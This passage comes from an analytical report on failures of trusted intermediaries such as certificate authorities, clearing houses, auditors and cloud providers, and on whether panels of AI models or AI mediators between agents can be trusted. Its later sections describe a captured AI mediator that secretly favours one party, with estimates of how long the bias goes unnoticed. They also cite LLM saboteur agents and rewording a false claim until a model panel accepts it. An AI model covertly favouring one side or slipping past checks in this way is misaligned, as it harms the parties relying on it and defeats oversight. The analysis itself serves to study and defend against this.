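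Farrell and Newman's 2019 account now looks too optimistic about American restraint over the internet. They noted that the United States had written exceptions into its sanctions to keep Iranians online, because it believed open communication served its interests. In the judges' case, it used the same body of law to cut officials in allied countries off from everyday online services.

Guillou has called on the EU to apply its blocking statute to the court sanctions. That would give European banks a legal reason to keep serving the judges, but the statute did not stop Swift from suspending Iranian banks in 2018. The court has also decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package. This should make its documents and email less dependent on an American company, but it will not restore the judges' access to credit cards.

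## What these failures have in common and where they differ

Swift's network was working normally when it cut off Iranian and Russian banks, which is one reason people still disagree about whether Swift failed. Most of the other institutions plainly failed to deliver the service they had sold. The table compares twelve cases. In the Wirecard row, the trusted third party is the auditor, EY.

| Case | Service sold | Kind of failure | Who noticed first | Start of trouble to public knowledge | Who bore the loss | Closed, rescued or kept |
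|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Vouching for websites | Breach | DigiNotar's own test | 10 weeks | Users in Iran, the Dutch state, certificate customers, the owner | Closed |
| Paris, 1974 | Guaranteeing trades | Breakdown | The clearing house | 8 days | Sugar sellers, trade associations, shareholders | Closed and replaced |
| Hong Kong, 1987 | Guaranteeing trades | Breakdown | The clearing house | Under a week | Shareholders, and traders through levies | Rescued |
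| Nasdaq, 2018 | Guaranteeing trades | Loss beyond a member's margin | The clearing house | Days | Mostly other members | Kept, fined |
| Nickel, 2022 | Running and guaranteeing trades | Breakdown, then cancelled trades | The exchange | 4 days | Traders who had sold at high prices | Kept, fined |
| MF Global, 2011 | Holding money | Misuse | Its own staff | 5 days | Customers (temporarily), other creditors | Closed |
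| FTX, 2022 | Holding assets, guaranteeing trades | Misuse | Insiders | Over 3 years | Customers, investors | Closed |
| Synapse, 2024 | Recording ownership | Breakdown, unexplained shortfall | Unclear | Unknown | App users | Closed |
| Wirecard, 2020 | Vouching for accounts | Vouching without checking | Journalists and short sellers | About 5 years | Shareholders, creditors | EY kept, fined |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Security software | Breakdown | Customers | Minutes | Customers, some insurers | Kept |
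| Microsoft, 2026 | Carrying messages | Breakdown | Users and Microsoft, minutes apart | 15 hours | Customers | Kept |
| Swift, from 2001 | Carrying messages | Outside orders and pressure | The New York Times (data access) | Nearly 5 years (data access), none (disconnections) | Excluded banks and their customers | Kept |

Some starting points are a matter of judgement. Microsoft's 15 hours begin when its servers started to fail, as described in The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026). Counting from the faulty update would make the duration more than three months.

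How long problems stayed hidden depended mainly on the type of service. People notice quickly when a payment doesn't arrive or their email stops working, so problems at clearing houses and cloud providers came out within days. A false certificate, audit opinion or account balance looks just like a true one, so these went undetected for weeks or years. MF Global's false reports lasted only days because the firm collapsed almost as soon as it began to misuse customers' money.

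### Do outsiders notice before supervisors?

The appointed supervisor is not known to have noticed the failure first in any of the twelve cases. Outsiders exposed the failures at DigiNotar and Wirecard, but in seven of the twelve cases people inside the institution knew before anyone outside did. Clearing houses, for example, learn within hours that a member has not paid, and MF Global's treasury staff could see that they were taking too much customer money.

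Outsiders mattered most when insiders kept quiet, and they usually had evidence the institution could not control. Chrome had its own list of Google's keys, and reporters had documents leaked from Wirecard and FTX.

Peregrine, the Iowa broker, is the clearest exception. The industry's own supervisor exposed the fraud there as soon as it could ask bank staff directly. Sweden's financial regulator also found faults at Nasdaq Clearing well before the 2018 default. In December 2016 it fined the company SEK 25 million for weaknesses that included a disaster plan with no scenario for a cyber attack (Finansinspektionen, 2016). The fine did not prevent the loss 21 months later.

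It is fairer to judge a supervisor by whether it noticed the underlying weakness in the preceding years than by whether it was first to notice a crisis that lasted five days. In Hong Kong the regulators had asked for more resources, and the Reserve Bank of Australia notes that the government ignored them.

### When it pays to hide a problem

Several institutions hid bad news when their survival was at stake. DigiNotar kept quiet for almost six weeks, the Caisse in Paris went on registering trades for a broker that could not pay, and MF Global reported surpluses it did not have. CrowdStrike and Microsoft were much more open, but that is weak evidence of better character, because they were unlikely to go out of business and could not have hidden failures their customers could see.

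Suppose disclosing a problem now would cost *D*, having someone else expose it later would cost *C*, and the chance of fixing it quietly is *p*. Hiding the problem costs less on average whenever (1 − *p*)*C* is less than *D*. If disclosure would cost €5 million and later exposure €10 million, hiding costs less when the chance of a quiet repair is above 50%. If disclosure would put the company out of business anyway, *D* and *C* are about equal, and even a small chance of a quiet repair favors hiding. DigiNotar's managers may well have seen their position this way.

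Hong Kong's guarantor is an exception. It openly warned that it would have to stop guaranteeing trades, because disclosure was its best chance of getting a second loan, which it needed to survive. Swift is the opposite exception. It kept the American searches of its data secret for years, although its survival did not depend on them, because it was complying with subpoenas for a secret programme and its users would have objected.

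A trusted third party can also stay silent for a long time because it doesn't understand what is happening. According to The Straits Times, Microsoft had little idea during those 15 hours that the scattered server failures were part of a larger problem.

If the calculation is right, harsh penalties for every disclosed fault will lead to more concealment. Browser makers seem to have understood this with Let's Encrypt, which promptly reported its own mistake and was able to leave more than a million faulty certificates in place. But leniency also weakens the incentive to be careful.

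### Growth and other changes

In some cases the business outgrew its safeguards. The Caisse, which had no default fund, registered 54,000 tons of transactions a month in 1971 and 1.9 million in 1974, a 35-fold increase, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia. In Hong Kong, monthly trading in index futures rose almost twentyfold in 16 months, while the guarantee had almost no financial backing. Volume in Kuala Lumpur's one-month contracts grew by over 150% between 1982 and 1983.

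Growth is a poor general explanation for these failures. DigiNotar was a small company with a tiny business in website certificates. MF Global's trouble came from a new kind of bet. The Nordic power market had been shrinking for ten years when Einar Aas defaulted, and in a shrinking market a position of constant size becomes harder to sell every year.

A broader explanation that covers more of the cases is that safeguards fitted conditions that had since changed, and nobody had rechecked them. Nasdaq's margin discount relied on Nordic and German prices moving together. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that Microsoft had concentrated its load tests on weaker machines with fewer processor cores. That is normally the cautious choice, since weak machines tend to fail first, but this defect did more harm on newer machines with more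 cores.

Even this broader explanation does not cover FTX. Its automatic sales of under-collateralised positions might have worked for every customer, but the founders switched them off for Alameda.

### Punishment and replacement

Five of the twelve institutions closed, one was rescued and six carried on. The Caisse, MF Global, FTX and Synapse closed because they had run out of money. Only DigiNotar closed because browser makers and the government stopped trusting it. The six survivors are all hard to replace, which seems to support the idea that punishment depends on how easily users can do without an institution rather than on how badly it behaved, but the closures are limited evidence for this because most of them were not punishments.

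Certificate authorities allow a better comparison because the same browser makers judged them all. Symantec's size gave it about 19 more months but did not save its certificate business. Browser makers stopped trusting Entrust for conduct they partly tolerated at larger authorities. Being hard to replace therefore seems to affect the speed and form of punishment more than its likelihood.

Nasdaq Clearing's treatment fits this pattern. In its decision on the 2018 default, Finansinspektionen (2021) cited the company's systemic importance as a reason for a large fine of SEK 300 million, twelve times the fine from 2016. The regulator let the company keep its licence both times. In 2016 it said the faults were not serious enough to justify withdrawal, so the company's behaviour did affect the decision, at least officially. It is hard to know whether a regulator would say the same about a clearing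 house that was not systemically important.

BNP Paribas also paid a heavy fine but kept most of its dollar-clearing business. Fines like these hurt shareholders without forcing customers to go elsewhere. Managers seldom pay the fines themselves, so they fear them less than prison sentences like the 25 years given to the founder of FTX and the 50 years given to the owner of Peregrine.

### Remedies that have faced a real event

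All three failed clearing houses lacked a default fund. Such funds have since covered losses at other clearing houses at least twice. In December 2013 a small Korean broker defaulted after a trading error, and the surviving members of its clearing house absorbed more than $40 million in losses, the BIS reports. Nasdaq's members also absorbed €107 million in 2018. Both clearing houses stayed in operation, though careful members paid for another member's mistake.

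Margin passed a larger test when Lehman Brothers failed. Clearing houses around the world closed out or transferred Lehman's derivatives within weeks, and according to the BIS, the collateral Lehman had provided was enough in all but one case. Electronic bank confirmations ended a twenty-year fraud at Peregrine within a day or so. Certificate Transparency has a mixed record, since it exposed Symantec's bad certificates but did not help Cloudflare until somebody read the logs.

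Staged releases and rollbacks, the main remedies after CrowdStrike, worked poorly in 2026. Microsoft's faulty July update had passed its tests and run worldwide for months, so undoing recent changes on 12 November had no effect. Engineers had to write a new update that restored the old behaviour.

Six weeks earlier, a staged rollout had failed in a different way. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), a temporary restriction had paused system updates for a group of network gateways. When it expired on 30 September, many updates that should have rolled out gradually resumed at once, and the resulting requests overloaded a shared control service. Some gateways also reported themselves healthy before they had recovered their settings, so the update moved on to their backups and took both out of service. The incident affected 33 regions.

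One safeguard did work that night. After about 30 minutes of failed attempts to fetch their settings, those gateways loaded a stored copy of the last settings known to work. They recovered more than three and a half hours before engineers fixed the wider problem.

A day earlier, a regional outage of Microsoft's AI services had lasted nearly six hours, largely because health checks kept restarting servers that could not reach a working database. Amazon's health checks had gone wrong in a similar way in October 2025, and Amazon had published a full account of it. Evidently, a fix that one company adopts, even publicly, does not protect another company's customers.

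The EU's blocking statute is the clearest failure among the legal remedies, because it did not stop Swift from suspending Iranian banks in 2018.

Many of the other reforms are untested or not yet in force. No authority has used the new powers to take over a large failing clearing house, and no clearing house is known to have needed the EU's second layer of capital. The 47-day limit on certificates does not take effect until 2029. The US still has no final rule requiring banks to do the daily reconciliation that might have caught Synapse's shortfall. Britain had reportedly designated Microsoft as a critical supplier before the November outage, but probably too recently for inspections to have changed anything.

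### How often such institutions fail

This report includes these twelve cases because something went wrong in each. They are good evidence of how intermediaries fail, but they cannot show how often intermediaries fail, and they can mislead readers about the causes.

A trait shared by failed intermediaries is linked to a higher risk of failure only if it is less common among survivors. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 intermediaries fail, and that 9 of those 10 had grown quickly. If 900 of the 990 survivors also grew quickly, fast and slow growers failed at about the same rate, roughly 1%. If only 200 did, 4.3% of fast growers failed, compared with 0.13% of the others, so fast growers were about 34 times as likely to fail.

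Some clearing houses survived, and comparing them with those that failed supports firmer conclusions than the failures alone could. No clearing house outside Hong Kong failed in the 1987 crash, and London survived the 1974 sugar collapse with lower margins than Paris, so thin margins alone cannot explain the Paris failure. The BIS draws a similar contrast between Lehman's portfolio, which was fairly balanced and part of a much larger market, and Aas's, which was a single concentrated bet in a small one. These comparisons point to the danger of one customer whose position is too large for the rest of the market to take over.

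The selection also makes supervisors look worse than they are, because nobody writes up a weakness that an inspector finds and the firm repairs, or a bad file that a staged release stops after 1% of machines. It makes intermediaries look better than they are, because a firm that misuses customers' money and repays it by evening leaves no case to study.

The best available base rate is the BIS count of three clearing house failures in about fifty years. Converting this to a yearly risk requires the number of clearing houses. If there were 30 on average, an assumption made only for illustration, the three failures occurred over 1,500 clearing house years of operation, or one in every 500. With only three events, the estimate is imprecise, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 170 to one in 2,400.

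The answer also depends on what counts as a failure. The BIS lists several near-failures. Two large American clearing houses had difficulty collecting margin in October 1987, and a Brazilian one almost failed in 1999 after a devaluation led two members to default. Adding these three, the Korean and Nasdaq losses, and the nickel crisis would triple the count to nine. All three outright failures came before 1988. Clearing houses now hold far larger reserves but also guarantee far more trades, so the old failure rate could be too high or too low for today.

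Cloud outages are much more common and usually much less serious. Microsoft alone had the two disruptions of almost six hours each at the end of September 2026 and the day-long email outage six weeks later. Since 2011, browser makers have rejected at least six of the hundreds of certificate authorities, mostly for breaking rules rather than because of a known intruder. That count leaves out undetected breaches, whose number is unknown.

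One measurement of auditors, the Gujarat pollution experiment, did not start from a scandal. Its repeat measurements showed that auditors whom the plants chose and paid had missed most of the plants above the particulate limit. In that market, auditors normally vouched for plants without proper checks.

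## Whether several intermediaries are safer than one

Adding intermediaries can make users safer or expose them to more danger, depending on how many intermediaries have to fail before users suffer.

### Any one, two of three, or all three

Browsers accept a certificate for any site from any authority on their list. Suppose the list has 100 authorities, each with an independent 1% chance of issuing false certificates in a given year. As in the earlier example of 100 separate intermediaries, the chance that at least one fails is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), but here a single failure can endanger every user instead of just one. With ten authorities, this weakest-link model gives a chance of just under 10%, so a browser maker can make users safer by removing authorities, even ones that are no worse than the rest.

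Now suppose a certificate needs approval from two of three authorities. In this threshold model, a false certificate gets through only if at least two of them fail. There are three possible pairs, and all three might also fail, so the chance is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or 0.03%, about 34 times lower than with one authority. Chrome's demand for timestamps from logs run by different operators uses the same principle.

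An intermediary may also be unavailable when users need it. The table is based on assumed chances for each intermediary: a 1% chance of approving something false and a separate 1% chance of being unable to answer.

| Approval needed from | Chance of a false approval | Chance that nobody can get approval |
|---|---|---|
| One intermediary, with no alternative | 1% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 3% | 0.0001% |
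| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 3% |

Only the two-of-three rule improves on a single intermediary in both columns.

### When intermediaries share a weakness

These figures assume that the intermediaries fail independently. Nuclear engineers learned to distrust that assumption, because reactors rely on duplicate pumps and valves that can all fail for the same reason. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) defines common cause failures as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". A simple model of them uses a "beta factor", the share of each component's failure risk that comes from a cause common to all of them.

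If the beta factor is 0.1, each of the three authorities has a 0.1% risk from the shared cause and a 0.9% risk of its own. The chance that at least two fail becomes

0.001 + 0.999 × (3 × 0.009² × 0.991 + 0.009³) ≈ 0.0012

or 0.12%. The two-of-three rule is still about eight times safer than one authority, but most of the 34-fold improvement has gone. More authorities would hardly help. Requiring three of five would cut the risk to 0.001% if they were independent, but with the shared cause it stays at 0.1%.

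The IAEA guide suggests 0.1 as a presumably conservative value for a first rough screening of reactor parts. No comparable figure exists for intermediaries, and the value could well be higher for firms that run the same software in the same cloud. The guide tells engineers to look for a common manufacturer, location or maintenance procedure, and warns that components of different designs may contain identical parts. It cites an analysis of the Surry nuclear plant in Virginia, which found that steam could disable all three of the plant's backup feedwater lines, even though two had electric pumps and one had a pump driven by a turbine.

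### What traders lose with several clearing houses

Suppose a bank owes €100 million on trades at one clearing house and is due €100 million on identical contracts at another. The two positions can't cancel out, so the bank has to provide margin at the first clearing house and rely on the second to pay.

Duffie and Zhu (2011), in *Does a Central Clearing Counterparty Reduce Counterparty Risk?*, found that this loss of offsetting can make even a single clearing house increase total exposure if it handles only one kind of contract. For example, dealer A could lose $100 million on credit default swaps, which insure against a borrower's default, if dealer B failed, while B could lose $150 million on interest rate swaps if A failed. These amounts offset, so B's net exposure to A is $50 million. If the credit default swaps move to a clearing house, B's exposure to A rises to $150 million.

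Their model has *N* traders and *K* classes of contract. All exposures are independent, equally variable and normally distributed. Without a clearing house, a trader's expected exposure is proportional to (*N* − 1)√*K*. It grows with the square root of *K* because gains in one class partly offset losses in another. If one class moves to a clearing house, exposure becomes (*N* − 1)√(*K* − 1) + √(*N* − 1). The working version of the paper, Duffie and Zhu (2009), gives the condition for this to be an improvement:

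*K* < *N*² / (4(*N* − 1))

With ten traders, the right-hand side is 100/36, or about 2.8, so clearing one of five classes makes matters worse.

| Ten traders, five classes | Calculation | Exposure per trader | Compared with no clearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clearing house | 9 × √5 | 20.1 | 100% |
| One class cleared | 9 × √4 + √9 | 21.0 | 104% |
| A separate clearing house for each class | 5 × √9 | 15.0 | 75% |
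| One clearing house for all five | √9 × √5 | 6.7 | 33% |

With 26 traders, clearing one class would reduce exposure from 55.9 to 55. Duffie and Zhu also proved that if one clearing house for a class reduces exposure, adding a second for the same class is never efficient. This is one reason moving interest rate swaps from LCH into the EU would be expensive.

The model treats a dollar of exposure to a clearing house like a dollar of exposure to another trader, and leaves out chains of defaults. So it shows that splitting trades among clearing houses increases exposure, but not that a single clearing house is safer overall. In the second row of the table, a trader's exposure to the clearing house is already 50% larger than its exposure to any other trader. *Does central clearing reduce counterparty risk in realistic financial networks?*, a follow-up with more varied networks, found cases in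 which a clearing house raises average exposure but makes it less variable, which a cautious trader might prefer. With several clearing houses, each would see only part of a large position, as each of the Kuala Lumpur trader's six brokers did.

### Splitting a key or a calculation

A single service can also spread trust internally. *Designing Trusted Services with Group Controls* (Szabo, 2000) uses the example of a safe. If the safe has one combination, any dishonest employee who knows it can steal the contents. If it needs two combinations, each known to a different group of staff, a thief needs help from someone in each group, or has to trick one of them. Szabo's *Distributing Authorities and Verifying Their Claims* calls this "the principle of required conspiracy" and describes how cryptography can extend it to any number of people.

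A threshold signature does this for a signing key. Here is a two-of-three version with very small numbers:

1. The key is the height of a straight line at zero. If the key is 5, the line might be *y* = 5 + 3*x*.
2. Each of three trustees gets one point on the line, at *x* = 1, 2 or 3. Their secret shares are 8, 11 and 14. One point tells a trustee nothing about the key, because a line through it could start at any height, but two points determine the line.
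3. To sign a document, two trustees each make a partial signature with their own share.
4. A computer combines the two with fixed weights. For the first and third trustees these are 3/2 and −1/2, because 3/2 × 8 − 1/2 × 14 = 5. The result is the signature that the whole key would have produced, but nobody has had to put the key back together.

Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that keeps only remainders. Trustees can also create the shares jointly, so that no one ever knows the whole key. Some types of signatures need extra steps because their partial signatures don't combine so simply.

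Secure multi-party computation can spread a whole calculation in a similar way. Suppose an exchange wants to know a client's total position at two brokers, who hold 40 and 25 contracts for the client and don't want to disclose their figures. Each broker splits its figure into three random-looking numbers whose sum ends in that figure. The first might use 17, 61 and 62, which make 140, and the second 80, 9 and 36, which make 125. Three servers each receive one number from each broker and add the two together, giving 97, 70 and 98. These sum to 265, and the last two digits tell the exchange that the client holds 65 contracts. Even two servers working together could not work out either broker's figure. Multiplying or comparing hidden numbers is harder than adding them because the servers must exchange many more messages.

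### Where splitting trust stops helping

Requiring several keys does not ensure that their holders are independent. In March 2022, thieves took about $600 million in cryptocurrency from Ronin, a network built for an online game, where withdrawals needed five of nine keys. One company held four of the keys, and an old arrangement still let it use a fifth. Similarly, one stolen login gave access to all eight of DigiNotar's certificate servers.

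Honest, separate keyholders can still all be deceived if they use the same software. In February 2025, every required signer at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved what looked like a routine payment. Hackers had altered the web page the signers used, and the approvals gave the hackers control of about $1.5 billion. Multi-party computation is also vulnerable to false information, since the servers can't check whether the position a broker enters is true.

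Members of a group can also collude, and making this harder increases the risk that the group cannot act at all. In its 2025 election, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) gave each of three trustees a share of the key and required all three shares to decrypt the result. One trustee lost his share, which made it "technically impossible" to obtain the outcome, according to the IACR's statement, reproduced in *When your security is too secure*. heise online's *WTF* observed that these experts had apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. The IACR had to hold the election again, and Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025) reported that it would switch to requiring two of the three shares, which will also allow two colluding trustees to read the votes.

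Repeating an election takes little more than time, but a market in trouble may not have that time. During the nickel crisis, everyone at the London Metal Exchange with the power to suspend trading was off duty as the price soared. A rule requiring three of them to agree would have made the delay longer. A service can reduce this delay by letting any one person pause it but requiring several to restart it or move money, though a single malicious or mistaken person can then cause an outage.

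### Language models that make the same mistakes

A panel of AI models is an inexpensive way to get several opinions, but those opinions may not be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, Helm, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another, Hugging Face's. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm and 42% on Hugging Face. If they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers, they would have agreed 33% and 13% of the time. These baselines are somewhat too low, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even independent models would agree more often than random choice predicts.

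Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and design. Choosing the best models from competing companies therefore gives less diversity than it seems to.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula for the effective number of votes from *k* voters with average correlation *r* then gives

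*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Even an unlimited number of such models would be worth 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes. The panel was right 72% of the time, hardly better than its best member, whereas independent judges would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. "Wrong" means disagreeing with the most common human answer, which is debatable on ambiguous sentences. But human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes across the three datasets Kohli used, so ambiguity is unlikely to explain the whole result.

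Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. In their simplified model, where every member has accuracy *p* and the correlation between members' underlying judgements is *ρ*, the error rate of an infinitely large majority vote is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √*ρ*)

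where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They measured correlations averaging about 0.6 between openly available models from different families. At that level, if each model is right 80% of the time, an infinite committee is still wrong 14% of the time. Three independent voters of the same accuracy would be wrong only 10% of the time.

Choosing how many votes to require still helps. Li and Hai found that setting the threshold according to the relative harm of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cut losses by about 13% compared with a simple majority. Also accounting for the correlations raised the reduction to 16%.

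Pairwise correlations can still understate how often a whole panel fails. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), about two and a half times as many as their pairwise correlations predicted. Chen explains the excess with a shared shock that makes every model fail at once, which is essentially the common-cause model from reactor safety. Some of the 17 failures could also come from errors in the answer key or the automatic grading, which would cause every model to be marked wrong.

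Question format also mattered. Of 79 graduate-level science questions, the number that every model got wrong rose from almost none when they could choose from a list of answers to ten when they had to write their own.

A majority vote can be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote provided no way to identify which one. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found that a block of related models can make a vote less accurate than its best member. Five of the 17 image-reading models it tested belonged to one family, and on some questions they made the same errors and outvoted the best model when it was correct.

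Different models are still better than copies of one. Li and Hai found that asking the same model three times and taking the majority answer barely helped, because its errors were nearly identical each time. In one of Chen's tests, three different models of similar quality beat three answers from the best model by 2.7 percentage points on average. But these experiments used ordinary test questions. Someone trying to get a false claim past a panel can keep rewording it until every model accepts it, which will be easier the more weaknesses the models share.

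## What an AI mediator between agents would need

An AI mediator is a model, or a panel of models, that receives information from several agents and recommends, settles, certifies or carries out what they do together. For example, agents for two companies trading goods could each tell it the price they would accept, and it could choose a price in between, confirm delivery and release the payment. Clearing houses, auditors and custodians normally do these jobs separately, so an AI mediator that did all of them could fail in any of the ways they do.

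### What exists so far

Agents already use shared intermediaries, mostly ordinary companies. In August 2026, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance launched a service that lets agents such as ChatGPT and Claude trade on users' accounts, according to *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade*, an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. The service has no built-in limit on losses, so users have to set their own.

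*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) gives the Australian government a framework that sorts agent systems by the rules their owners share. One organisation may control all the agents, several may agree on common rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. A neutral mediator seems most useful where several organisations share rules, because they can't control each other's agents but can agree on a mediator.

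*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compares mediation with seven alternatives in a simulated market. Eighteen agents, all running the language model DeepSeek-V3, each produced one of three goods and gained only from consuming the other two, so they had to trade, without money. An agent lost 1 point for each unit it produced and earned 3 for each unit it needed and consumed. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. Every agent was instructed to maximise its own points and told that it owed the others nothing.

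Before trading began, the agents proposed designs for a mediator and voted on them. Each design specified whether the mediator would carry out a trade on the proposer's terms, split the difference or cancel, both when the two sides handed it the trade and when only one did. The agents then chose for each trade whether to use the mediator, which was free. When both sides used it, neither could cheat. From round 51, Ng and Shen added agents programmed to always cheat, and by round 151 there were 16 of them. The table gives the honest agents' average points.

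| Mechanism | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Agents can cut links with cheats | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Automatic regulator with fines and suspensions | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Talk alone | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with penalties | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator | 206 | 189 | 852 |
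| Paying to punish others | 189 | 160 | 685 |

With a mediator, honest agents earned 29% more than with talk alone, and the advantage grew as more cheats arrived. Contracts did worse than talk because they took several steps and agents often refused them or let them expire. Agents made only 2,717 trades under contracts, compared with 12,563 with talk alone. Mediation spread its gains less evenly than the automatic regulator did, with a Gini coefficient of 0.221 compared with 0.068 (0 means everyone has the same).

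Ng and Shen then replaced the simple cheats with agents that ran on the same language model and were told to sabotage the market. The most damaging of six versions cut honest agents' earnings by 13.3%, mainly by making honest partners distrust each other, but trade continued.

Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, so these results are less firm than they look. Their first version of the sabotage raised honest agents' earnings by 14%. They attribute this to the extra trade the saboteurs brought, but chance alone may be able to change the result as much as the strongest attack did. A more basic limitation is that the mediator was fixed code inside the simulation, which nobody could bribe, break into or switch off. The experiment therefore estimates what a faultless mediator like Szabo's deity would be worth to agents, and provides little evidence about real mediators.

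*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) proposes a narrower service that tells agents whom they are dealing with. Each organisation runs a certificate authority that can vouch only for its own agents. A similar rule would have stopped browsers from accepting DigiNotar's certificate for Google. The organisation receiving a request also checks that the calling agent is running its approved model, tools and standing instructions. The full set of checks raised the share of simulated attacks stopped from 43% to 84%. Every attempt to swap an agent's model succeeded without the checks and failed with them. The checks don't cover malicious instructions hidden in a request's data, which is a serious gap for a mediator because its work is largely reading such data.

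### A captured mediator in the game of chicken

Two delivery robots with different owners meet at opposite ends of a narrow bridge, and each can go or wait. This is the game of chicken. In the table, the first number in each pair is player 1's payoff.

| | Player 2 goes | Player 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 goes** | 0, 0 (crash) | 7, 2 |
| **Player 1 waits** | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

An honest mediator picks one of the three crash-free outcomes with equal probability and privately tells each player what to do. Each player then averages (7 + 2 + 6)/3 = 5.

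Neither player can gain by disobeying. A player told to go knows that the other is waiting, so going earns 7 and waiting only 6. A player told to wait knows that the other is equally likely to be going or waiting. Waiting earns (2 + 6)/2 = 4 on average, while going earns (0 + 7)/2 = 3.5. The messages have to be private, because a player who knew that both were supposed to wait would go.

Now suppose player 1's owner captures the mediator and makes it always send player 1 first. Player 1 gets 7 in every round and player 2 gets 2. Even if player 2 knows this, it does best to wait, since going would cause a crash and earn 0. The fact that agents keep obeying a mediator is therefore no evidence that it is honest. Capture can also happen without a bribe, since a company that both runs the mediator and sells agents has a reason to favour its own agents.

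An honest mediator tells player 2 to wait in two rounds out of three. The chance of *n* such instructions in a row is (2/3)ⁿ, which falls below 1% at 12 rounds, so player 2 needs about 12 rounds to notice that the mediator has been captured. If player 2 can also see what player 1 does, five rounds are enough, because an honest mediator sends player 1 first in only one round out of three.

Occasional cheating is much harder to detect. If the mediator favours player 1 in a tenth of rounds and is honest in the rest, player 2 has to wait 70% of the time instead of 66.7%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of rounds it needs is about

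((1.645 × √(0.667 × 0.333) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / 0.0333)² ≈ 1,200

By then player 2 has lost about 360 points because of the cheating, and player 1 has gained about 240. Seeing player 1's moves would cut the wait to about 320 rounds.

Agents may also check a mediator's work less carefully the longer it behaves well. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Yujiao Chen, 2026) measured this among teammates in a game where four agents had to work out a shared password. Checking a teammate's part cost a coin, and an agent that submitted a wrong password died. When a teammate was reliable in game after game, four of the six models tested checked roughly 60–85% less than the same models with no memory of earlier games. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, went from 4.9 checks a game to 1.3.

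Checking less was usually sensible in Chen's game. The model that never cut back did worst in every scenario with an unreliable teammate, mostly because it hesitated for too long. Checking increased again after a teammate made a mistake, but those mistakes tended to be noticed because they could kill someone. A mediator's slight bias towards one side might never be noticed, and so might never prompt more checking.

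### Dependence on a few model providers

Agents and the mediators between them would probably run on models from a handful of companies. Haranas lists a series of Claude outages in August 2026 among the year's ten biggest cloud outages, along with one that affected Google's Gemini. *Degraded performance of multiple models* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's status page by the monitoring service IsDown, reports that several Claude models had raised error rates for about seven hours on 5 August. IsDown also recorded 1.6 hours of errors on 13 August, 39 minutes on 16 August when users could not log in, and 3.4 hours of overload errors from several models on 24 August. With a 28-minute incident on 20 August, the total is about 13 hours, or 1.8% of the month, though not every request failed.

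Outlook Business' *Claude users reported problems across Chat, Code, the app and API* quotes a user who warned that people running automated tasks overnight would "find their work undone in the morning". A summary can be finished the next day, but a half-finished settlement is worse because one agent may have delivered its goods while the other has not yet paid.

A shared model that keeps running but gives wrong answers could do more damage than an outage, since agents built on related models tend to make the same mistakes and may not notice them. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), written by two Federal Reserve researchers in a personal capacity, models a large group of agents built on one foundation model. As the group grows, the agents' separate mistakes average out, but the risk from the shared model stays the same. The paper concludes that monitoring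 and later repairs cannot remove this risk, and that the remedy is to limit dependence on any one model in advance. Its numbers are only illustrative, so the size of the risk in practice remains unclear.

### The Binance theft

In October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, partly by using one of its own AI tools. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarises the company's account:

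1. In June an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were.
2. In September a fake recruiter contacted another engineer, who was looking for a job. After several interviews, including a video call with a supposed chief executive, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware.
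3. On 20 October the attackers used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take over the systems of two wallet developers.
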